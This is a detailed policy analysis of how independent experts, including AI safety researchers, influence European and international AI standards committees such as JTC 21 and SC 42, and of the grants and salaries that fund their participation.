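The definition works worst for a researcher who plans to sell audits. Suppose an academic with no company income argues that the standard should require outside audits of every high-risk AI system, and intends to start an auditing firm once it is published. The academic meets the definition today but could make a lot of money from the requirement. The requirement may also be a good idea, since independent audits can find dangers that a company has missed or hidden.

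The conflict is greater when the committee decides who is qualified to do the work. JTC 21 has a project on the skills and knowledge that professional AI ethicists should have. Alessio Tartaro of the University of Sassari presented it at one of the workshops that Caetano and Amirabdollahian describe. Clear requirements could protect customers from unqualified advisers, but anyone who hopes to train, certify or employ AI ethicists has a financial interest in what those requirements are.

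An academic with plans of this kind should at least declare them. A funder could go further and make a dedicated participant promise not to sell services related to the standard for a year or two after publication. This would prevent the most obvious conflict of interest, but take away one of the few private returns available to someone without a company's backing. The funder would probably have to pay more, or help participants find their next job, to recruit equally good people.

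## How much an independent participant can change

Independent participants who only comment usually change very little. Those who help write the draft seem to change much more, although most of the evidence comes from participants' accounts of their own work. The public record doesn't yet connect any AI safety organisation to a particular requirement in a JTC 21 or SC 42 standard.

It helps to separate four kinds of result, because people often offer evidence of one as if it proved another.

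| Result | Example | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | A researcher joins the group drafting a robustness standard | The list of members |
| An accepted comment | The editor adopts the researcher's wording on rare failures | The committee's record of comments |
| A changed requirement | The published standard makes companies test for rare failures | Successive drafts, and a reason to think nobody else would have asked |
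| Changed behaviour | Companies run the tests and fix what they find | A comparison of company practice before and after |

Most of the evidence on how much an independent participant can change is about accepted comments or changed requirements. But an accepted comment may only correct a typo, and a changed requirement has no effect if every company already meets it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025) says all ongoing projects are confidential, so outsiders can rarely check whether a comment was accepted or a requirement changed.

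ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June 2025, agreed on a set of comments on the risk management and quality management drafts, and sent them to Working Group 2. The account that CEN-CENELEC published ends with comment resolution still under way, so it doesn't show whether the comments changed anything.

### Years of comments for a few lines

The best-known examples of participants having little influence come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews. Philippe Saint-Aubin said that ETUC's suggestions for a 60-page standard appeared in a single footnote. Chiara Giovannini recalled that ANEC contributed to another standard for six years and changed one line.

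Company experts may not do much better than this. David Filip, who leads an ISO working group on AI trustworthiness, said even people from industry are "lucky" if one to three lines of their contributions survive editing. By that measure, ANEC's one line was fairly normal.

The comparison is slightly too favorable to the committees, however. A company with four experts could hope for up to 12 lines, while a lone academic could hope for three. A company also doesn't need to change anything if the draft already matches what it does, so its expert could attend six years of meetings, contribute no words, and still be happy with the result.

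Much of a standard's text isn't really open to negotiation. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, for example, includes a long sample of the risk management draft, prEN 18228, in the version that went to public enquiry in May 2026. All 13 of the draft's terms relating to the AI Act come from the Act itself, with small edits, and all six of its testing terms come from an existing software testing standard. But eight of its 13 terms about people, such as "vulnerable group" and "absolute right", cite no outside source, so JTC 21's experts presumably wrote them. A human rights lawyer had a much better chance of adding a sentence to those definitions than a testing specialist had of redefining "test plan".

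Some lines also matter much more than others. A footnote normally just gives extra information, whereas the draft's definition of harm affects what a company has to look for at every later step. The draft takes that definition from an ISO and IEC guide but adds interference with fundamental rights. It then defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so the added words broaden both.

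Good evidence made no difference to an international standard that Giovannini worked on, which set maximum surface temperatures for household appliances. ANEC collected evidence from scientific experts in burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe, but the industry representatives preferred to keep them. Giovannini believes they did so because safer appliances would have needed thicker or different materials, which cost more. The manufacturers may remember it differently. This example comes from outside AI, and the institute said in 2023 that nothing suggested JTC 21 had this problem at the time.

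If Giovannini is right, a safety researcher shouldn't expect a good study to win a change that would cost most committee members money. Formal ways to contest a decision are weak too, since she found votes even harder to influence than a standard's text and said that appeals take so much work that ANEC files fewer than it would like.

### Results that chairs noticed

Two of the more encouraging examples come from people who were running the work, which makes them more believable than a participant's own claims.

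Filip told the Ada Lovelace Institute that Saint-Aubin had shaped his ISO group's agenda. Saint-Aubin, a trade unionist, helped write the roadmap for the group's future standards and pointed out where they could support decent work, one of the UN's development goals. The others had mostly thought about the goal on industry and innovation. Saint-Aubin's comments on 60 pages ended up in a footnote, so he seems to have had more influence when the group was still deciding what to work on.

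Ansgar Koene chaired a group on algorithmic bias at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes standards. He said that participants without a computer science background had the idea for two annexes, one on cultural differences in bias and one on how different legal systems treat it. Without these participants, the standard would not have had either annex. Social scientists also led the work of identifying who might be affected, and found groups beyond those the law specifically protects.

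Koene's example is unusual because he could say what would have happened otherwise. Still, an annex that helps companies adjust a risk assessment is a smaller change than a new requirement, and the IEEE's members and procedures differ from JTC 21's.

Adam Leon Smith, who represents BSI in JTC 21, said he would welcome an expert on homelessness in work on a banking standard, but not necessarily an expert on voting rights. An AI safety researcher who has spent years testing models will probably be more useful working on a robustness draft than arguing for caution in general.

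### The few people who write the text

One more active participant could matter more in JTC 21 than the committee's size suggests. It has about 300 registered experts, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reported over 1,000 specialists in the national mirror committees in May 2025. But one expert Gornet interviewed in 2024 estimated that only about fifteen people were really active across all the working groups, and another spoke of a "hard core" of two or three who were present everywhere.

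If the estimate of fifteen active members is right, one dedicated participant would increase the active membership by almost 7%, but the number of registered experts by only about 0.3%. This is the best argument that a single person can matter.

The number is only the impression of one insider, though, who was complaining about colleagues who register and do nothing. It is also unclear what counts as active. Someone who writes to the group twice a year about one clause might not count, but could still change that clause. The work also became much busier in 2025, when the drafts reached the ballot stage. Even if the true number was fifty, most registered members were still contributing little.

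The shortage of active people lets newcomers take on important roles. One of Gornet's interviewees said that people with no background in standards, or even in AI, sometimes quickly become editors or convenors if they show an interest. Some of the technical experts she met had written most of a standard or led one, and still doubted that they were qualified. Participants' lack of expertise can also be a concern, since another interviewee had met people who joined a group on natural language processing to learn what it was.

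The head of a small company told Gornet that once the firm had mastered a new subject and others saw it was in charge, "the balance of power changed between us and the big groups". The firm also sells advice on standards, so it has a reason to exaggerate its influence. But the story is plausible, because large companies may not yet have a position on a subject that nobody has standardised. On surface temperatures, by contrast, ANEC faced manufacturers whose products and factories were already built around the existing limits.

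An active member can also recruit others. One interviewee had brought about fifteen people into CEN-CENELEC, and others said openly that they look for people who share their views. Civil society experts also form alliances with academics and small firms on particular points. An independent participant may achieve more by persuading three good colleagues to join than by writing another hundred comments.

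### What an editor can and cannot do

The editor of a standard writes the draft that other participants comment on. When experts suggest different versions of a clause, the editor usually drafts the compromise.

The editor's proposed response to a comment also determines who has to persuade the group. Suppose a company asks the group to delete a requirement to test for rare failures. If the editor proposes rejecting the comment, the company has to ask for reconsideration and win over the group. If the editor proposes accepting it, anyone who wants to keep the requirement has to notice in time and argue for it. The requirement is more likely to survive in the first case, even if the same people hold the same opinions in both.

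Consensus rules limit an editor's power. An editor can't keep a clause against strong opposition, even if the clause is right. One of the experts Gornet interviewed put a good majority at around two-thirds, but in practice the threshold depends on the decision, and objectors also need good reasons.

Large companies can make opposition look broader than it is. One interviewee presented a proposal, and within ten seconds seven people raised their hands to object. They came from different countries but worked for the same company under the same team leader. Another interviewee said a company can block a text by arguing about one paragraph for three hours, until the other experts get fed up and leave. An editor can reply to objections but can't tell people to stop making them.

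Experts often do challenge editors' decisions, and the countries can overrule the whole group, as they did with the first version of EN 18286.

Editing a standard takes a lot of time. Spending just five minutes on each of the 1,288 enquiry comments on EN 18286 would take 107 hours, not counting meetings. An editor also has to get the standard published, so an independent editor may have to write and defend a compromise they think is too weak, while an ordinary member can keep objecting. Someone who cares about one clause might therefore do better as an ordinary member with a friendly editor.

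### Questions the committee won't answer

Some requests fail because the committee doesn't think it has the right to decide. Koene told the Ada Lovelace Institute that JTC 21's experts "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy". They prefer to write procedures and documentation rules and leave public authorities to decide what level is acceptable.

James Davenport, another BSI representative, gave the example of hiring software that has to shortlist ten people from 70 male and 30 female applicants. A list with equal numbers of men and women would include five women, while a list that matches the applicants would include three. Davenport pointed out that no EU or UK law specifies which is right, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect a standards committee to settle what politicians haven't. He therefore doubted that civil society experts could help the committee interpret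 such terms.

A committee in which companies hold most of the seats seems a poor place to decide what fairness means. But if the committee avoids the question, each company answers it for itself. According to *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025), the documents JTC 21 had published on data quality and bias by mid-2025 avoided the hard questions about what bias is and how to reduce it.

The risk management draft fits Koene's description. According to iTeh Standards, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but doesn't specify acceptable levels. It has detailed sections on how to choose the criteria, plan tests and control risks. An independent participant could realistically have argued for a stricter procedure, such as making companies record who set the criteria and why. A proposal to ban any system with a failure rate above 1% would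 almost certainly have been rejected, however good the evidence.

### The Commission's power to refuse

An expert who is overruled in the committee has one more chance, because the Commission can refuse to cite the standard. Complying with an uncited standard gives no presumption of conformity.

The Commission declined to cite a standard on lifts because it failed to meet accessibility requirements. Giovannini told the Ada Lovelace Institute that representatives of Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers made up most of the group that drafted it. They chose a colour contrast for the button panels that was too low for people with impaired vision. ANEC took part in the work, but Giovannini's account doesn't establish that ANEC's arguments caused the refusal, since the Commission could have noticed the problem on its own.

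The institute, citing a Commission report on 2016 to 2020, says that the Commission frequently declines to cite standards because its consultants find that they don't meet the law's requirements. Danish Standards (2025), which runs JTC 21's secretariat, says in slides for a committee event that the Commission assesses standards for the AI Act without consultants. It also mentions intensive input from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act. Officials who judge a standard may therefore already know which arguments came up while JTC 21 was writing it.

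This gives an expert a good reason to put an objection in writing even when it is bound to fail. The most useful objection shows that the draft conflicts with the law. Article 9 of the AI Act, for example, requires companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. If a draft let companies choose the metrics after seeing the results, an expert could point to the conflict, and the Commission would have a strong reason to refuse the citation. An objection that the threshold should be 99.9% rather than 99% would be much weaker, because the Act doesn't set a number.

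Experts can also compare a draft with what the Commission has said it wants. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the characteristics expected of the standards. The slides list the centre's papers as guidance on controversial topics. The European Commission (2025) said in its letter to Corporate Europe Observatory that it wanted specifications that comprehensively cover all elements of the Act's requirements. An expert who finds an element missing from a draft can quote that letter.

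The Commission can influence a text long before the final decision. It received the risk management draft before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). One of Gornet's interviewees recalled that industry at first opposed the AI trustworthiness framework and that the Commission's support helped the framework survive.

The Commission can refuse a standard, but that doesn't improve the text, and it leaves companies without a standard when existing delays have already helped postpone the high-risk rules. The Commission may therefore accept a mediocre standard to avoid another year of waiting. It also says it can't interfere with technical content that meets the legal objectives, so it is little help to an expert who wants more safety than the law requires.

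*European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) concludes that the Commission has robust ways to control standards bodies, but that using them could damage the integrity and legitimacy of the whole system. Companies might reasonably ask why they should negotiate in a committee if officials rewrite the result. An objector who appeals to the Commission over every lost argument could also lose allies in the committee, and would probably do better to appeal only over one or two clear conflicts with the Act.

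### What AI safety organisations have changed

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, holds the most important known roles. Its standardisation lead, James Gealy, is co-project leader of JTC 21's risk management standard, according to the AI Standards Hub. He also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an SC 42 document on benchmarking and red-teaming advanced large language models. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Gealy is another newcomer who reached a leading role, having come to AI standards after fifteen years in the space industry.

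The risk management standard could gain legal weight under the AI Act, but only for high-risk systems. The SC 42 document deals directly with the kind of models that most concern AI safety researchers, but as a technical specification it ranks below a full international standard.

Gealy's profile lists his roles but doesn't name any requirement that he added, changed or saved. The sample of the risk management draft doesn't show what he contributed either, because it names only JTC 21 as the author. It has sections on testing, foreseeable misuse and the total risk that remains after a company has taken precautions. A safety organisation would want all of these, but the AI Act already requires companies to deal with them. The medical device standard ISO 14971, from which the draft takes at least one definition, also leaves it to companies to set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

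A participant's influence is easy to overstate. For example, 5Rights, a children's rights charity that takes part in JTC 21, could plausibly claim credit for a note in the draft that describes people under 18 as a vulnerable group. But Article 9 already requires companies to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18, so the committee might well have written something similar without the charity's help.

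The AI Standards Lab and the Future of Life Institute have had even less visible effect on the standards themselves. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended a $200,000 grant to the Lab. Koen Holtman of the Lab and Tekla Emborg of the Institute updated a public guide to JTC 21 in June 2025. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023) explains how the process works and who takes part. That can help other researchers join, but it isn't evidence that a requirement changed.

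The three organisations may still have achieved something. A project leader in a committee with few active members has probably influenced a good deal of text. But a funder can't tell from public information whether SaferAI's work greatly improved the risk management standard, slightly improved it or only got it finished sooner.

SaferAI could release its five most important comments once the standard is published, which iTeh Standards expects on 30 March 2027. Readers could then compare the comments with the final text.

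JTC 21 could also help. According to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, the committee's inclusiveness group wants it to give due consideration to the concerns of all interested groups, and plans to propose indicators that working groups can use to check their progress. If these included the shares of companies', academics' and nonprofits' substantive comments that the committee accepts, outsiders could at least see whether some groups' comments are accepted much less often than others'.

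### Whether developers behave differently

There is no good evidence yet that an independent participant's work on an AI Act standard has changed what developers do. EN 18286 has been a harmonised standard only since October 2026, and the other requested standards aren't finished.

A stricter text may also change less than its supporters hope. One of the experts Gornet interviewed explained that under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets its own performance requirements, documents them and shows that it has met them, and an auditor checks this. The expert argued that fixed thresholds would soon become obsolete. Critics replied that the company has so much discretion that certification is pointless.

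A standard that sets no limit on errors could improve the product at one company and only add paperwork at another. Suppose one firm decides that its hiring software may wrongly reject 1% of qualified applicants, while another accepts 5%. Both might comply if they give reasons and keep good records. The first firm may have improved its software because the standard made someone consider what error rate was acceptable, while the second may only have hired a person to fill in the forms.

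To tell whether a standard changed what companies do, researchers would need to compare their practices before and after it. A convincing case would be a company that delayed a product because a test it had never run before found a serious fault. The first high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so such cases may take a while to appear.

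## How independent participants have been paid for

Independent participants have been paid through permanent EU grants to organisations such as ANEC and ETUC, short EU grants to individuals, foundation grants, and salaries at AI safety nonprofits. The permanent grants are the most dependable, but AI safety organisations can't get them. A safety researcher who wants to work on standards for several years will probably need a nonprofit to pay their salary throughout.

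| Way of paying | Who pays | What it covers | How long it lasts | Who chooses the person | Main barrier it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent EU grants | The EU | Up to 95% of an organisation's eligible costs | One year at a time, with regular renewal | The organisation | Only four organisations can apply |
| StandICT.eu | The EU | Part of an individual's costs | A short period, then a new application | Outside evaluators | Unstable income |
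| European AI & Society Fund | Foundations | A group of nine consumer experts | One project | ANEC | The project can end before the standards are finished |
| Salary at an AI safety nonprofit | Donors | Up to a full-time job | As long as the donations last | The nonprofit | No seat of its own on the committee |

### Permanent EU grants

The EU's 2012 standardisation regulation (Regulation 1025/2012) provides the legal basis for funding the four Annex III organisations. EISMEA, an EU agency, manages the money. It signs a framework agreement with each organisation, then invites it each year to apply for a grant. The 2026 invitation offered €5.8 million in total, according to EISMEA's *Support to organisations representing Small and Medium-sized Enterprises (SMEs) and societal stakeholders* (2026).

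EISMEA's *Call for proposals to conclude a Framework Partnership Agreement* (2025) sets out how the agency expects to divide the money. Applied to the 2026 budget, its percentages give these amounts:

| Organisation | Interests it represents | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | 35% | €2.03 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | 30% | €1.74 million |
| ECOS | The environment | 25% | €1.45 million |
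| ETUC | Workers | 10% | €0.58 million |

The percentages can change, and the budget is a maximum. That may be why the Commission reported a lower figure to the Ombudsman, about €4.2 million a year for all four.

A grant covers at most 95% of eligible costs, so ANEC would need about €92,000 from other sources to use its full share. ANEC and BEUC note in their joint paper that ANEC also gets money from the European Free Trade Association, whose members include Norway and Switzerland.

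ANEC had ten people in its Brussels office, according to EUbusiness' *ANEC*, a profile written when the EU still had 28 members. If ETUC spent its whole share of the grants on dedicated participants, it could pay for about five at the middle estimate of €110,000 a year.

However, the grants have to cover every subject, not just AI. EISMEA's call lists AI as one of six example areas, alongside 5G and 6G, renewable energy, charging points for electric cars, accessibility and the Internet of Things. If ANEC spent a sixth of its share on AI, that would be €290,000 a year, enough for two or three dedicated participants. The real proportion could be very different, since ANEC also works on consumer products such as household appliances.

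ANEC, ECOS and ETUC receive operating grants, which contribute to an organisation's general yearly budget. Small Business Standards receives an action grant, which pays for a defined project. Operating grants suit standards work because an organisation can keep an expert through a quiet period without inventing a new project.

The framework agreement is based on a two-year plan and doesn't oblige EISMEA to award any grant. But EISMEA expects to sign only one agreement for each type of grant and interest, and only the organisation that signs it can apply for the yearly grants. ANEC is therefore much less likely to go unfunded in a given year than a researcher in an open competition. This funding presumably helped ANEC spend six years on a single standard.

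To qualify for EU funding, organisations that represent consumers, workers or the environment must be free of industry, commercial and other conflicting interests. They depend on the Commission for this funding, and the Commission also decides whether to cite the standards they work on. Applicants for project grants must show that their plans fit the EU's standardisation strategy.

ANEC seems willing to criticise the Commission despite its position. In 2024, ANEC and BEUC complained that the Commission's AI Act proposal gave standards bodies too much room to interpret the law by leaving terms such as bias undefined. ANEC also wants a permanent team inside the Commission to replace the consultants who normally assess harmonised standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*.

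The Commission has no direct say in who speaks for ANEC. Consumer organisations in each country appoint individuals by consensus as ANEC's members, its director-general explains in *ANEC*, an interview with KAN, a German organisation for workplace safety standards. These members help set ANEC's strategy. Other experts represent ANEC in JTC 21, and its Digital Society Working Group briefs them, according to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*.

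ANEC invites other civil society organisations to join that working group. A safety nonprofit could use it to pass a technical point to someone who has a seat in JTC 21, without paying for its own. It would have to present the point as a consumer issue, which is easy for a faulty credit-scoring system and harder for risks from frontier models.

### Short EU grants to individuals

StandICT.eu gives grants to individual experts who work on digital technology standards. It is the best-known source of travel money for academics in JTC 21, but some experts Gornet interviewed in 2024 said the grants were too small in total and badly distributed. A few dozen people receive them across all digital technologies, which leaves little for AI.

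The critics' main complaint was that recipients couldn't rely on the money. Experts have to apply again each time, and StandICT.eu often turns down well-established experts. Its evaluators are independent but don't always know from the inside how standards committees operate, so they may not recognise which applicants do most of the committees' work.

Even a strong applicant is unlikely to win a long run of grants. An expert who followed a standard for three years on six-month grants would need to win six in a row. If the expert already had the first grant and had a 70% chance of winning each of the next five, the chance of winning all five would be only 17%.

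Another of Gornet's interviewees welcomed the grants: "It is not much, but it supports our activity". Even a modest grant can be enough to let someone take part if they have other income, as the French consultant Bezombes did.

The most detailed favourable account comes from Eva Marečková, a consultant who helps small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. She had never seen a standards committee before her StandICT.eu fellowship, which placed her in JTC 21's Working Group 4. Ten days after she got access to the documents, the group's minutes recorded a definition she had proposed. Seven weeks later, she and another expert had submitted seven comments on the same draft to the public enquiry through the Czech standards body.

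Marečková also valued the fellowship's mentoring. An experienced colleague could tell her whether she was doing things correctly, which removed most of her anxiety in the first weeks. Many of Gornet's interviewees had to learn the procedure alone, so mentoring may be worth as much to a newcomer as the money. It also costs little if a mentor spends an hour or two a month on it.

Neither account is strong evidence about the programme as a whole. The harshest criticism in Gornet's thesis comes mostly from one academic, while StandICT.eu published Marečková's story partly to attract applicants. Her story also covers only about six months, so it can't show whether she will stay until the committee finishes the standard.

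The two accounts may describe the same policy from different sides. A programme that turns down established experts has more money for newcomers like Marečková. This makes sense if the experts will carry on anyway, since a newcomer's grant then adds a person to the committee. But if an expert leaves, the policy is a mistake, because the newcomer will need months to learn what the expert already knew. StandICT.eu could reduce this risk by offering some two- or three-year grants to people with a record of active work.

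StandICT.eu funding doesn't guarantee independence either. Marečková's business advises small firms on AI, and she sees her knowledge of their practical problems as her main contribution to the committee. That knowledge is useful, but a consultant whose clients have to follow the standard wouldn't count as independent. A funder that wants independent participants has to ask applicants who else pays them.

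The programme has continued since Gornet's interviews. Marečková won her place in the second call of its current phase, StandICT.eu 2029, whose name suggests it will run until that year. An expert who started now could therefore apply for support while JTC 21 finishes the first AI Act standards and begins to revise them. Funding after 2029 would probably depend on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

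### Foundation grants

In 2025 ANEC used a grant from the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations, to set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight EU countries. The group met in Brussels on 28 and 29 April for training in AI standardisation and talked to staff from the Commission's AI Office and the office that manages CEN and CENELEC.

ANEC planned for the experts to follow JTC 21's work at both national and European level. The national work fills an important gap left by the permanent EU grants, because national mirror committees decide how each country votes. The eight countries have about half of the EU's population, which gives them a lot of weight in European ballots. But seven of them had only one expert, and one person has little influence in a committee full of companies.

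ANEC doesn't say how much the grant was worth, or whether it paid for the experts' time as well as training and travel. If it covered only training and travel, the experts or their employers were donating the time, which is the most expensive part of the work. At 120 hours each, nine people would contribute 1,080 hours a year, about two-thirds of one full-time job.

ANEC expected the task force to stay active throughout 2025. If it had stopped at the end of that year, it would have missed the last month of the enquiry on EN 18286 and the whole enquiry on the risk management draft, which began in May 2026. A foundation can't predict a committee's delays, but it can tie the end of a grant to a stage in the process, such as the close of the public enquiry.

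Another grant paid for a two-and-a-half-hour training session for civil society groups on 3 October 2025. The project included a checklist for judging whether a draft AI Act standard protects fundamental rights, which groups could use when commenting during an enquiry. The first enquiry on an AI Act draft began that month. People can keep using the checklist after the grant ends, even if they never join a committee.

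The Mercator Foundation had already funded a project by ANEC and BEUC, from 2022 to 2024, that aimed to give civil society groups the tools to take part in AI standards work. Foundations have therefore supported consumer work on AI standards at least twice, but through separate projects. ANEC could keep its knowledge between the two because the EU was paying for its permanent staff. A new nonprofit without such funding could easily lose its only standards expert before the next project began.

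Foundation money makes ANEC a little more independent by giving it a source of funding besides the Commission. It also lets ANEC choose the experts itself, whereas StandICT.eu leaves that to outside evaluators. But a foundation's priorities can change before a standard is finished.

### Salaries at AI safety nonprofits

AI safety nonprofits can make standards work part of someone's job, as SaferAI has done with its standardisation lead, James Gealy. The nonprofit chooses the person without needing an evaluator's approval, so it can send someone with rare knowledge, such as how to test a large language model for dangerous behaviour.

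ANEC tells civil society groups that they may already have staff who understand AI, but that many will need to hire an outside expert. AI safety nonprofits have an advantage over most consumer groups and trade unions because they often have technical staff, who mostly need to learn how committees work. JTC 21's experts complained more about a shortage of people than of courses.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $200,000 grant for the AI Standards Lab, worth about €174,000 at $1.15 to the euro. At the middle estimate, that would pay for a dedicated participant for 19 months, less than half of the 41 months that EN 18286 took from request to citation. Covering all 41 months would have cost about $430,000. The Lab may also have spent the money on other things, such as guides for people outside the committee.

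Salaries offer good continuity only if the nonprofit can afford to commit to them. A researcher with a permanent contract at an organisation funded one year at a time is not much more secure than a StandICT.eu fellow. If an organisation loses its only donor, it may have to withdraw its expert in the middle of comment resolution, whereas it can survive losing one of several.

A funder could reduce this risk by paying for three years at the start, or by promising an extra year if the standard is late. Either would also help in negotiations, because companies would have less reason to wait for the independent participant's money to run out.

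Donors can affect independence too. A nonprofit whose largest donor strongly prefers one approach to AI safety may find it awkward to argue for another in a committee. This conflict is weaker than a company's financial interest, and many committee members have strong views. But the nonprofit still has good reason to let its expert decide how to respond to each draft, and to tell the donor so in advance.

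### Older national schemes

Sweden's model is broader than the EU's. According to information Sweden gave the European Commission, the Swedish government has tasked the Swedish Standards Consumers and Workers Council with helping people outside business take part in Swedish, European and international standards work.

The council's remit is broader than that of the EU grants. It includes "other non-business NGOs with a broad societal interest" as well as consumer, worker and environmental organisations, so a Swedish AI safety nonprofit might qualify. It also extends to the international level, which matters for work in SC 42. ANEC and BEUC have asked every EU country to designate national organisations for this purpose and give them adequate public funding.

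France's research tax credit helps companies with their fees and with costs incurred while employees attend official standards meetings. Academics get no such help with their hours. A small grant that let a university replace an academic's teaching hours would correct some of this imbalance.

### What a year of work costs

The schemes are easier to compare per participant-year, which here means 1,600 hours of work, or one full-time job for a year. Only ANEC's figure is calculated from a real grant budget. The others use the salaries, fees and travel costs from the earlier budgets.

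| Example | Assumptions | Cost to the funder per participant-year |
|---|---|---|
| ANEC | €1.74 million and ten staff | €174,000 |
| Nine part-time experts | 120 hours each, a €1,250 fee, one €500 trip and 20% overheads | €124,000 |
| One full-time nonprofit employee | The middle budget for a dedicated participant | €110,000 |
| One fellow | A €5,000 grant for 300 hours of work | €27,000 |

ANEC's figure is probably the least reliable because it combines a 2026 budget with an old staff count. It also includes office staff and other spending, such as meetings and support for outside experts. The grant may support more than ten people's work, in which case the real cost per participant-year is lower.

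The fellowship looks cheap because the funder pays only €5,000, a third of the cost. At €50 an hour, 300 hours of work are worth €15,000, and the fellow or their employer donates the remaining €10,000. That may suit a consultant who gains customers from the work, or a professor with a secure salary. A junior researcher has to work in the evenings or give up. Small grants therefore tend to attract people who can already afford to take part.

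Nine part-timers cost about 13% more per hour than one employee because each needs a trip and perhaps a membership fee. But they give the funder people in eight national committees, which decide how their countries vote. A full-time employee usually belongs to just one, but can attend almost every meeting of a working group and perhaps become an editor. The employee is better value while the group is still writing a draft, and the part-timers are when it is about to go to a vote.

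### Funding in 2025, 2026 and after

The EU offered the Annex III organisations €5,773,000 in its 2025 invitation, according to EISMEA (2025), and €5.8 million in its 2026 invitation, an increase of 0.5%. With inflation at 2%, the budget's purchasing power would have fallen by about 1.5% while work on the AI Act standards was intensifying. EISMEA's estimate for 2027 is also €5.8 million, so another small cut in real terms is likely.

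The bigger uncertainty is funding after 2027, when the EU's current long-term budget ends. At the EESC hearing in March 2026, Sophia Zakari of SMEunited, which represents small firms, asked for dedicated money in the next budget for organisations such as Small Business Standards. In *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation*, ANEC asks for stable EU and EFTA funding for all Annex III organisations.

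They have good reason to ask early. The October 2026 reform proposal includes stronger duties to involve civil society and academics, but those duties wouldn't pay for anyone's time. If the next budget provided less, ANEC and ETUC might have to choose between AI and their other subjects just as JTC 21 starts to revise its first standards.

### What money doesn't fix

To get an Annex III seat, an AI safety nonprofit would need the right purpose and mandates from most EU countries, so funding alone isn't enough. ANEC and BEUC have proposed a simpler route, in which the Commission would name additional civil society organisations in each standardisation request. These organisations would get free, direct access to the work as long as they contributed actively. The Commission could then invite a safety nonprofit to work on a particular AI standard without giving it a permanent role in standards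 for unrelated products, such as toys or lifts.

Even a well-funded European organisation has little presence in international committees. Consumer interests make up less than 1% of the participants recorded in ISO's technical bodies, according to an internal ISO assessment that ECOS cites. This also affects European standards, since about 34% of CEN's standards came from ISO and 74% of CENELEC's from the IEC as of June 2023. Annex III organisations can comment when a European committee processes an international text, but ECOS warns that their influence there can be limited. For a safety researcher who wants to influence SC 42, money for a place in a national delegation is likely to be more useful than money for an organisation with rights only in Europe.

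A grant doesn't put a researcher's name on a standard, but a competitive fellowship gives them a CV entry that a hiring committee can check. StandICT.eu also publishes some fellows' stories, though this publicity probably helps consultants more than academics.

Confidentiality makes it hard for a funder to tell good work from mere attendance. Marečková's account shows what a participant can disclose. She reports how many comments she made, which draft stage they concerned and how the group handled her definition, without naming anyone who disagreed. But she doesn't give the wording of the definition, so a reader can't judge whether it mattered. A funder could ask its participants to publish their own comments during the public enquiry, when the draft is open to everyone. The funder could then have a specialist compare those comments with the final standard.

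## Whether funding standards participants is a good use of AI safety money

Paying a newcomer to join JTC 21 now is probably a poor use of money for a funder who mainly worries about the most advanced AI models, because the AI Act standards don't cover those models and several drafts are already at a late stage. The case is better for paying an expert who is already active, or for supporting SC 42's document on testing large language models. A funder who also cares about harm from systems such as hiring software has more reason to pay for work in JTC 21.

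The argument for funding depends on six claims:

1. Standards will affect how companies build the most dangerous AI systems.
2. Without independent participants, the standards will be worse for safety.
3. A funded person can change the text.
4. Independent participants lack money, more than talent or the right to take part.
5. The change will come in time.
6. The same money would do less elsewhere.

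If a funder considers the six claims independent and each 80% likely, the implied chance that all six are true is about 26%.

### Do the standards reach the most dangerous systems?

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) made the best-known case for using standards to reduce the risks of advanced AI. International standards bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, and Cihon hoped they could do the same for AI safety. One proposed standard would have researchers complete a checklist before starting a project, recording what the system should do, how they would make it robust and how they would check it. Another would set one worldwide method for measuring AI systems' abilities, which could later help governments reach agreements.

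JTC 21 isn't writing either of these for frontier models, because the Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wants to test the Code of Practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

Supporters can reply that frontier models end up inside high-risk products. A company that builds hiring software on an OpenAI model needs evidence that the software works, and could demand test results from OpenAI in its contract. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, and some thought contracts could spread standards this way. But Roberts and Ziosi point out that general-purpose models have customers in many industries, so few buyers are powerful enough to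 insist on such terms.

SC 42's document on benchmarking and red-teaming, which SaferAI's James Gealy edits, deals directly with large language models. Singapore announced the proposal in April 2026, when it hosted an SC 42 plenary for more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, according to Indiplomacy (2026). But nobody has to follow the document, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that few organisations adopt international AI standards, because they have little incentive to. ISO/IEC 42001 is an exception, and Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as one example of its use.

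The interviewees also said that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards committees because their products work without common standards.

Even a standard written for frontier models might not change what the leading developers do. *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally. One commenter, evidently Cihon, supported the post but warned that standards have difficulty influencing "the vanguard". They usually spread practices that the leaders have developed to everyone else. This could still prevent an accident at a less careful company, but it wouldn't solve a problem that the leaders haven't solved themselves.

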